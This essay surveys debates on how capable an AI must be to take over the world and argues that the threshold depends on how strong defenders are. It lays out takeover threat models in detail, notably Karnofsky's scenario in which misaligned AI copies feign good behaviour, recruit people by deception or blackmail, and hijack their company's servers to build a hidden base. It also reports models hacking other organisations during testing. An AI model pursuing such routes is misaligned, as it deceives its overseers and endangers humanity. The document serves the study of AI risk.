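# How the Capability an AI Needs for Takeover Changes as the Rest of the World Grows More Capable

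## What it means for an AI to be able to take over

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes, in a way that humans cannot reverse. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" that he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to "take control". Researchers have since written extensively about how likely a takeover is and how it might happen. Much of their work depends on how capable an AI would have to be to take over, which they often leave vague.

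Many AI systems could take over even while competing with one another. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human or institution rules the world. Competing AI systems could leave humans in the chimpanzees' position. However, an AI-run attack that killed millions and wrecked the AI's own hardware would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, because no human or AI would control the world afterwards.

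Takeover takes both an inclination and an ability. The inclination usually comes from misalignment, meaning that the AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Carlsmith adds that such an AI must also make plans in pursuit of its goals and understand well enough how power over people would help those plans. Ability is separate from inclination but affects it. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI with worse odds has a harder choice, because a failed attempt would leave it worse off.

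The takeover threshold is the least capability that would give a particular AI a substantial chance of takeover in a given world at a given time. Discussions of where it lies often refer to two levels of capability, human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI is about as good as skilled professionals at most work that people do on a computer. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this notion standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both terms are used loosely. Carlsmith lists three meanings of "human-level AI": a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, a system that can do whatever a given person can do, and a state of technology in which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

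### Three opponents

Both landmarks compare an AI with individual people. A superintelligence outperforms the best mathematician, the best programmer and the best negotiator, each in their own field. But an AI that tried to take over would not face people one at a time.

An AI's capability could be measured against a single human, humanity without AI, or the civilisation around it when it acts. Humanity without AI means eight billion people with their armies, laboratories, firms and governments, and with every technology except AI. The surrounding civilisation means everyone and everything the AI would have to overcome, including the other AIs that people and states use by then.

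The gaps between these thresholds can be very large. Carlsmith notes that beating the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not imply beating the best human collectives equipped with the best available technology, which he takes to include aligned AI. An AI that writes better exploits than any living hacker may still lose to a security team of two hundred people who have the source code, the logs, the power switch and an AI of similar strength that checks the same code.

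The yardsticks are easy to confuse because, while AI was weak, humanity without AI and the surrounding civilisation were nearly the same opponent, and a writer could switch between them without error. The two grow further apart as AI spreads into defence, policing, research and administration. Carlsmith notes a related confusion over the word "superintelligence", which some people use for a system that in some loose sense exceeds the cognitive performance of all human civilisation. He finds it unclear how to understand that, and adds that civilisation's cognitive abilities change over time. An AI that could outthink the whole civilisation of 2020 might not outthink the much more capable civilisation of 2026.

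### The world inside each definition

Every definition of a takeover-capable AI has a world built into it, sometimes in a phrase that is easy to miss.

Carlsmith's definition compares an AI with individual humans and ties the value of its skills to the world of 2021. He says that an AI has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, at advanced levels of performance, "grant significant power in today's world". The tasks he has in mind include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He meant the condition to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, and he chose to make it too broad rather than too narrow, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, alone or even in aggregate. He had yet to hear of a capability threshold both necessary and sufficient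 for danger and doubted that one exists. He also says that the link between task performance and real power can shift dramatically as technology and society change. That point matters more here than the definition itself, because an AI could remain just as skilled at a task while the skill came to grant it much less power.

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Whether an advantage is large enough depends on whom one has to dominate. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

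Writers on the subject often return to the early nuclear age. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior American officers argued for a preventive war. That option dwindled even though the American bombs got no worse. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, traces the change to the Soviet Union acquiring bombers and then intercontinental missiles. Whether the American advantage was ever decisive is disputed. In a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, led by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, two participants disagreed about the Soviet Union rather than the yield of the bomb. One took the American monopoly as the canonical case of a decisive advantage. The other answered that a country that had survived losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942 would also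 have survived losing a few cities.

pimpale also tightens Bostrom's term. On this version an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues. The clause about will has an odd consequence. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might give the advantage to a terrorist group and give nothing to a democracy, which would never release it. What counts as sufficient capability therefore depends on the actor's constraints as well as on its enemies.

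*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines "prepotent" AI, deliberately avoiding the concept of superintelligence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no "concurrently existing collective of humans" could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. "Concurrently" refers to the people alive at the time, presumably with whatever tools they have. Actual humanity would not be unanimous. It would be divided and slow and would argue about whether anything was happening, so an AI could take over while falling well short of prepotence.

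*ARCHES* also says the danger can begin either when someone deploys a technology that is already prepotent or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. The paper is concerned with the loss of control from that moment on, but its wording allows for a case in which the AI stays the same and the humans around it become less able to stop it.

The definition at the far end includes no opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, another session of the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient, careful, internally coordinated agent with those capabilities and no rivals could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. Because the definition excludes rivals, the threshold stays fixed however capable the rest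 of the world becomes. On this account, most of the difficulty of takeover comes from opposition.

### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, initially defined takeover-capable AI as AI that would have a more than 25 percent chance of taking over if it were motivated to try and no other actor had access to powerful AI systems. This included indirect routes, such as escaping and building a stronger AI under its control that could take over, helping its developers seize power, or allying with an adversary of the United States.

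The "no other actor" clause is useful because it excludes everyone else's AI, so we can assess how strong a system is without guessing what its rivals will have by the time it acts. In effect, Greenblatt measures the system against humanity without AI.

A critic replied that the clause has too much influence on the result. If a frontier AI company or a rival state knew for certain that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could take its time developing better systems. Those systems would give it a huge advantage over everyone, and a forecaster might well put its chance of world domination above 25 percent. Since Greenblatt counted takeovers that run through better successor systems and human partners, today's models might already qualify, even though nearly all of the 25 percent would come from the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI and rather little from the models themselves.

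The critic considered ways out. One was to require that the AIs themselves, and no human patron, hold the power at the end. That would plainly exclude current systems, but it did not seem to be what Greenblatt had meant. The critic's own preference was to drop the capability level and define two events directly:

- Theft of a model is catastrophic if AI-assisted takeover would be significantly less likely, say half as likely, in a world where frontier developers get good security at once than in a world where thieves first copy their current models and the developers then get equally good security.
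- Uncontrolled power-seeking is catastrophic if takeover would be significantly less likely in a world where developers acquire good judgement now about which models to deploy than in a world where they acquire it six months later.

Both tests measure how much the risk differs between two versions of the actual world, rivals included, and neither refers to the model's intelligence. This handles the problem cleanly, but the tests are hard to use because nobody can observe either world, so the answer rests on two guessed probabilities. Greenblatt had already considered notions of this kind and rejected them as less useful for reasoning.

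Under his revised definition, an AI is takeover-capable if plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions, within a few months, would no longer suffice to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI could meet this condition in two ways. First, it may be able to take over by itself, even against such interventions. A model that had secretly set itself up inside OpenAI's computers would not qualify if outsiders could defeat the attempt by forcing OpenAI to improve its security. Second, a human group may be able to use the AI to take over almost immediately, and could then resist any intervention.

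The critic again asked what plausible intervention could keep China's long-run chance of takeover at or below 25 percent if no other country could build powerful AI. China could build its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Greenblatt answered that delay counts as successful prevention. He was trying to identify the point at which "aggressive intervention by a bunch of parties is potentially still too late".

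This definition is better for most purposes because a government can act on it. It also now compares the AI with the surrounding civilisation, mainly with how quickly that civilisation can respond. An AI could become takeover-capable in this sense because it improved, because regulators lost their staff, or because the only people able to shut it down came to depend on it.

### One model, two worlds

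The differences are easiest to see with one imaginary AI model. Its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amount of hardware stay fixed. It can find exploitable flaws in most of the software in use in December 2026, and can carry out plans that run for weeks. In one case, its developers release it in December 2026. In the other, it first runs after ten more years of progress, when companies, governments and armies use much stronger AI every day.

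Whether the model has advanced capabilities under Carlsmith's definition depends on what "today" refers to. If it means 2021, the model has them in both 2026 and 2036, but that result is of little use in 2036. If "today" means the time of the assessment, the model qualifies in 2026 but may not in 2036. It would still outperform the best unaided humans at hacking, but stronger systems would have spent a decade searching the same software for the same flaws, so hacking at that level might no longer grant much power.

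The contrast is sharpest for decisive strategic advantage. Whether the model has one in 2026 is at least debatable, but by 2036 the same frozen model is outclassed by thousands of systems that would notice it and have no reason to let it win.

Greenblatt's first definition is the awkward one because it is unclear what to remove from the world when applying it. Suppose we want to know whether the model could take over the 2036 world "if no other actor had powerful AI". If we delete the other AIs but keep what they made, such as repaired software, new vaccines and better sensors, the model faces a harder target than in 2026. But by 2036 AI might run the electricity grid, the hospitals and much of the food supply, in which case deleting it would leave civilisation more helpless than in 2026. The definition does not favour either interpretation. This ambiguity was harmless while AI was marginal,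 but it grows as more institutions come to rely on AI.

On his revised definition, the verdict could also go either way. Institutions in 2036 might detect a rogue system in minutes and isolate it within the hour. Or they might have handed over so many functions to AIs that nobody could switch the AIs off. The world might also by then have enough automated industry to keep a population of AIs running without human help, which it does not have in 2026. Whether an advance makes a civilisation harder to overcome therefore has to be argued separately for each kind of advance.

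On most of these definitions, the same model can count as able to take over in one case and not in the other. The takeover threshold is therefore specific to a particular system and a particular world. How capable an AI must be to take over depends on what it would be taking over, just as how fast a runner must be to win depends on the other runners.

Unlike a runner, who can win a race just by being less slow than the others, an AI cannot take over merely by being ahead of everyone else. It also has to be able to do certain things, such as keep its own computers powered and repaired once it is in charge. Carlsmith writes that success depends on both the absolute capability of the system and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets. He refers there to the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers", which is roughly the difference between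 being very good at something and being able to use it to prevail against everyone else.

### The habit of a fixed level

Much writing about AI risk treats the threshold for takeover as a fixed level of capability that AI will reach one day, as in the question "when will AI be able to take over?" Companies' safety policies also set fixed thresholds, at which stronger safeguards must apply. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes such a threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability."

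A more direct example comes from the January 2026 comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, which announced a website offering a benchmark for AI takeover. Commenters discussed a figure of 40 hours from METR, a group that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Thomas Kwa described the figure as perhaps an initial guess at a warning line for, among other things, AI that copies itself and survives outside human control. He did not know the exact reasoning behind it, but in its support he said that people cannot really start viable companies on plans that take only about a week of work. He thought an AI that did the equivalent while continuously evading detection would have to use advantages that people lack.

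The 40-hour threshold assumes a particular state of the world. How much planning it takes to found a viable company depends on the economy, and how hard it is to evade detection depends on who is looking. If either changes, 40 hours becomes the wrong threshold, even though the model is measured as accurately as before.

There are good reasons to judge models against a fixed capability threshold. Decisions about safeguards need triggers that somebody can check, and developers can test a model before release but can't test a whole civilisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that dangerous capabilities may arrive before artificial general intelligence, however it is defined. This is a reason to watch for particular abilities rather than wait for general intelligence. The rest of the world also changes fairly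 little in the few months between one model and its successor, so a fixed threshold is a decent approximation if it is updated often.

Over longer periods, the level of capability an AI needs to take over changes as the rest of the world grows more capable. Forecasts that AI will reach this level in some year of the 2030s usually compare an AI from a decade in the future with the level needed when the forecast was made. Even without that mismatch, the level is hard to determine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus on which sub-abilities make up a given capability, and expected it to be difficult to forecast the level at which each capability becomes critical for a loss of control.

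### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now outperforms individual humans in a growing number of fields. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, treats mathematics as already automated. He expects AI research to follow, with much faster gains in capability within a year or two. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) is a published version of lectures given in November that sets out these views.

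There is less evidence about whether an AI could defeat the surrounding civilisation, and people interpret it differently. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 describes early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and more work on safeguards, and warned that otherwise a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed.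 Both warnings concern a smaller opponent than a takeover would have to defeat, although controlling the internet or a government would help an AI take over.

In a 2014 comment in Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano allowed that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with the world of that day, because the world was completely unprepared. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible, unless capabilities jumped rapidly and unexpectedly. Human-level AI now looks more than plausible, and he puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The two judgements are compatible, because he made an exception for rapid jumps in 2014 and expects very fast progress in 2026. He had also assumed in 2014 that the world would be preparing in the meantime.

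## Whether a takeover requires superintelligence

In the best-known accounts of AI takeover, the AI is a superintelligence. Bostrom's version has what he calls cognitive superpowers. It improves its own design, hacks software across the world, manipulates people, makes a fortune and hides its plans until nobody can stop them. It also designs weapons that are cheap and quick to build and can still defeat armies. Few people doubt that an AI with all these abilities could take over. But this shows only that superintelligence would be enough. The claim that nothing less would do needs its own argument, which goes roughly like this:

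1. To take over, an AI has to overcome the surrounding civilisation, including its states, armies and firms.
2. The AI starts with almost nothing. It has no territory, troops or money, and it runs on computers that other people own and can switch off.
3. To win from there, it has to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and only its skill can make up for what it lacks.
4. Human-level skill cannot make up for that much. No person could conquer the world alone, and neither could China, which is far more capable than any person.
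5. Therefore only an AI far above human level could take over.

People who think human-level AI would be enough accept this starting position but reason differently from it:

1. Civilisation owes its strength to large numbers of people of ordinary ability, who divide up work and share the results.
2. Whoever builds a human-level AI can run a vast number of copies of it.
3. The copies can earn money and do research, which pays for more hardware and so for more copies.
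4. They can put some of that hardware out of reach before people realise what is happening.
5. If enough of them work together, humanity faces an opponent with its own level of skill and comparable numbers, and it could lose.

The two arguments differ on whether an AI should count as one person and whether it has to be stronger than everyone else combined to win.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

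In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejects the comparison with a single person. He sets motives aside and asks who would win if people kept building AIs that coordinated to overthrow humanity. These AIs have no bodies and are no cleverer than capable people, but they can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

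His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computation human-level AI will need. He assumes that if such AI arrives around 2036, training it will take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy will take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computation used to train the AI could also run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took only three months, the same machines could run four times that many copies at once.

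Karnofsky rounds this to several hundred million copies. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He considers this a starting point, because the copies could do the work of well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders and use the proceeds to rent or buy more hardware. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks the population could soon reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

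Karnofsky thinks that unplugging the servers would make a takeover harder for the AIs but would not save us. In his scenario, the AIs become numerous without having to fight, because companies create them for profit and put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps in robots and weapons too. Meanwhile the AIs mostly behave. He compares them to a population on the edge of revolt, which avoids small, doomed attacks on the government and waits until it can act together. Some AIs steal or lie, but these incidents do not persuade the world to stop using AI.

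At some point the AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit people through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later. These people would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property.
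- They could exploit security flaws in their own company's servers, so that the machines seemed to be doing their normal work while they served the AIs instead.
- They could strike a deal with a government, or defend a piece of territory with military equipment that they already operated.

From then on the headquarters could grow like any business. It might become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. When it tried to take over, AIs elsewhere could join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would then lose the work those AIs had been doing.

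Karnofsky also considers a more careful world that allows human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computers. He finds this dangerous too, because the idle servers could run more copies of an AI. The researcher Carl Shulman has described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could copy itself, recruit a few people and expand with little competition.

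The arithmetic is simple, and people have done each of the steps before. Criminals hide money, and rebels recruit allies and set up bases. The case is weaker where the copies have to invent or manufacture something new, because more minds do not speed up everything. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but science has not obviously accelerated. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, much of it spent on testing and building. Governments could also blockade a headquarters and freeze its accounts. The AIs' best chance would therefore be to use existing weapons, networks and institutions.

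Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate. When people object that many companies and governments will have AI and balance one another, he replies that if the AIs share goals that conflict with ours, only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. His reply depends on whether rival AIs would side with one another, which is a large question in itself.

### How many copies, and how soon

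Karnofsky's estimate depends on the ratio between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. A larger model costs more to train and more per word to run, while more training data raises only the training cost. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that when developers improve models by adding both size and data, training costs rise faster than running costs, so the owner of a more expensive model can run more copies of it.

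But developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer about each task, as OpenAI did with its o1 model in 2024. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, which is roughly the size of the US armed forces and far short of a rival civilisation. The first human-level AI might even cost more than the people it could replace. It then couldn't pay for its own expansion, and researchers would have time to study it before it had much effect.

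This is a good objection to the claim that a vast population would appear on the first day, but a less convincing reason to think that it would never appear. Forethought also reports that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If running costs fell at the same rate, a hundredfold handicap would disappear in a little over three years, which might be long enough to prepare defences.

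Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that the number of AI copies matters much. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the idea that taking over the world requires a civilisation is an intuition about humans. They argue that an AI could be far more capable than any person, and that one running copy need not correspond to one person.

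They then argue that if the number of AIs did turn out to matter, there would soon be many of them. The hard part with computers is getting a machine to do something at all, and doing it fast and in bulk follows quickly. Speech recognition, video processing and real-time 3D graphics needed the most expensive machines for only a few years. Training a new human takes decades, but anyone with a trained AI can copy it onto as many computers as they have. So they expect that once AIs are smart enough to take over with a million instances, a million instances will soon be running.

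For example, they estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025, shortly after its release. They say this is closer to a small nation than to a civilisation, and that the instances were not all working in harmony. A million would be only five times as many. But the figure is a poor guide to how many people the instances could replace, because GPT-5 was not human-level, an instance can read and write much faster than a person, and the number running depended on customer demand. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves put little weight on the analogy.

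They are less interested in human-level AI because they do not expect it to last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* holds that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. If so, Karnofsky's copies might work on designing something smarter, and a superintelligence would carry out the eventual takeover. Human-level AI would still have been enough to start it. For anyone trying to prevent a takeover, the dangerous moment would be when people lost control of the human-level systems, possibly well before a superintelligence existed.

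### Conquerors with small advantages

The other disputed claim was that an AI must be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) tests this claim against three cases from the early sixteenth century, when small European forces conquered much larger opponents within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. On the way inland he won over groups that resented Aztec rule. He talked his way into the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000, and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The capital rose against him in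 1520 and drove him out with heavy losses, but the nearby city of Tlaxcala sided with him and he organised a general uprising against the Aztecs. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

Francisco Pizarro began with even less, entering Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, at the end of a civil war and in the middle of an epidemic. He came to the emperor promising peace, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months he gave orders through the emperor, then murdered him. He allied himself with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not have complete control until 1572.

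In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had largely done so. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he had more help from home than the other two. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder, but his ships were better. He too found local allies who were crucial to his success.

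Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary in all three cases but not enough to explain them. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to the Europeans' experience with strategy and diplomacy. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports along the African coast for more than a century. Their opponents had no such experience and often misjudged them.

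*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave after reading more of the history, describes conquest as largely a diplomatic process. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, which he does by winning battles and by becoming the person everyone expects everyone else to follow. He doesn't need to defeat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next. Kokotajlo says that from a list of the conquistadors' assets alone, he would have guessed that they could beat a force about ten times their size, but they beat empires about ten thousand times their size.

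So an AI would not need invincible weapons, and better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough. The war might even be between two groups of people, one of which wins with the help of AI advisers. The advisers might then end up in charge, using the people who obey them to control the rest.

The main objection is that disease made the American conquests possible. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, his heir and much of his court before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was fought over the succession. Old World diseases eventually killed perhaps 90 percent or more of the native population of the Americas. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Kokotajlo credits, considered disease the main cause of the American conquests.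 Kokotajlo added the caveat that his conclusions applied "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

His reasons for withdrawing it are fairly good. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if epidemics had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by nine tenths, the conquistadors would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size, which is almost as remarkable as beating opponents ten thousand times their size. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people also loses commanders, harvests and the habit of obedience. But Cortés had reached the capital and seized the emperor before smallpox did its damage, and his allies' grievances predated the epidemic.

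Another objection is that the technological advantage was not small. Some historians put the Aztec and Inca armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, since they lacked horses, metal weapons and dense formations of disciplined infantry. On this view, a Roman legion might have done as well if it could have crossed the Atlantic. When asked in the talk about Spanish armour that Aztec weapons could not pierce, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards also came close to annihilation several times, so their equipment cannot have made them nearly invincible. Their advantage was probably large in open battle and much smaller elsewhere.

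The cases show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined, but they do not show that a small advantage is usually enough. Perhaps a dozen other Spanish expeditions in the Americas starved. The successful ones faced empires that had many resentful subjects and had never encountered anything like them. Japan in the 1850s, by contrast, faced Western powers with much better technology, but its government had followed foreign affairs for years, and the Dutch had warned it that an American fleet was coming. Japan kept its independence and modernised. An AI that attempted a takeover would find plenty of divisions to exploit, but its opponents would know a good deal about AI and would be using it themselves.

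### Societies and their tools

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees with Karnofsky that human power is collective but draws a different lesson. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he has inherited the discoveries and institutions of millions of other people. An AI as clever as a person but without such a society would be in Alice's position.

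So an AI somewhat smarter than any human would not get technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace says that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

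This is a serious problem for stories in which a single AI makes a great discovery and wins. It is less of a problem for Karnofsky's population of 300 million copies, which would be enough to staff three thousand Manhattan Projects. But most of the Manhattan Project's staff built and ran industrial plants, which copies without bodies could do only with robots or human helpers. Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity has written down, so she thinks the importance of society does not make them less likely to outperform humans. However, she is unsure how much access to society AIs would have, because people may refuse to let them own property, vote or hold positions of power, and the money they earn will normally go to their owners.

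She also argues that the case for AI takeover proves too much, because it seems to apply equally to corporations. A large corporation has goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. Corporations cause problems but have not taken over the world. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. A company made up entirely of copies of one misaligned AI would not have that weakness. Grace accepts that such differences may exist and asks only that the argument for AI takeover include them.

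Grace's other objection is that human-level capability is "a moving target", because the relevant comparison is with people who have the best available AI and other machines. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. Non-agentic machines, which answer requests but do not pursue goals of their own, may give people most of an independent AI's capabilities. Grace expects the independent AI to keep an advantage in quick exchanges, where stopping to consult a tool wastes time, but the delay hardly matters for large, slow decisions. For example, someone who is bad at arithmetic may overpay for groceries but will use a calculator before buying a house.

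In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman develop a similar idea into a full argument against takeover. They distinguish AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from AIs with long-term goals, such as running a company for a decade or taking over the world. People can judge the result of a short-term goal by itself. Barak and Edelman accept that AI with long-term goals may exist, but they argue that humans would lose control only if such AIs were the only powerful ones in several key areas. Otherwise people could use short-term AI to keep up. They imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one that consists entirely of AIs, and they doubt that the second would have a great advantage.

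Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is hard to predict. In weather forecasting, sophisticated models do much better than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until nobody can do better than a rule of thumb. They think long-term strategy is similar, so extra intelligence helps engineers more than leaders. As evidence, they cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 on average, lower than the 7.4 of doctors, although they earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they say, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability.

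The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the human range of ability, and boards also choose people for their experience, connections and confidence. An AI might have other advantages as a leader, such as working without rest or keeping track of ten thousand employees at once. Barak and Edelman's chess example is also a problem for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a computer could beat computers alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since much stronger programs appeared, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. They reply that chess is far more predictable than life. But people with tools can already no longer match independent machines in chess, and the same may happen in other fields.

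Part of their case is also out of date. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, and they argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved little outside games. They expected it to struggle when rewards came long after the actions. OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to train o1 and later models to reason through long problems, and AI agents now carry out projects that take a skilled person days. This narrows the range of tasks at which people could count on being better than AI, though it doesn't show that AI can plan a decade ahead.

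The argument about foresight doesn't work against Karnofsky, because nothing in his scenario needs a plan that a person couldn't think of. Barak and Edelman's point about tools matters much more. If people have hundreds of millions of AI programmers too, they can look for the flaws that the rogue AIs want to exploit. They can also rewrite important software so that it comes with a mathematical proof that it does what it should. The copies on each side would then largely offset each other, and the result would depend on how many copies each side had, whether people could trust the ones that worked for them, and whether attacking was easier than defending.

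Barak took this further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he argued that humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago it might have ruled the world with them, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak agrees that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it were the only one. If many people and institutions have superintelligence, he thinks the outcome depends on how much of it they devote to defence and how much attackers devote to harm. He does not believe there is any absolute level of intelligence at which one misaligned system means doom.

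Karnofsky's argument implies that a takeover might not require superintelligence, while Barak's implies that even a superintelligence might fail. Both can be right because they describe different opponents. Karnofsky's AIs win by outnumbering and out-resourcing the people they face, and Kokotajlo's AI needs to be only as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was. Grace thinks AIs with the combined ability of a million twenty-first-century civilisations could probably take over, and adds "at least in the 21st Century". Barak and Edelman require an AI to be more powerful than future humanity with all its tools. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to advance and multiply so quickly that defenders will have little time to improve. These writers disagree about how strong the defenders will be, but they all compare the AI with whatever the defenders have when it acts.

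## A simple model of how the threshold moves when defenders grow stronger

Military theorists have long asked how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to succeed, and they call the answer the offence-defence balance. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the phrase can also refer to the damage that attacks do or to how stable relations between states are. The ratio of investments is the useful meaning for the takeover threshold.

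Older definitions treat the ratio as fixed. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a state that spends $1 million, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones would put the balance at 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. They suspect the ratio changes as both sides spend more, and built simple models to find out how.

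Their main tool is the contest success function, which economists use to study competition and conflict. It takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D and gives the degree of success S that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

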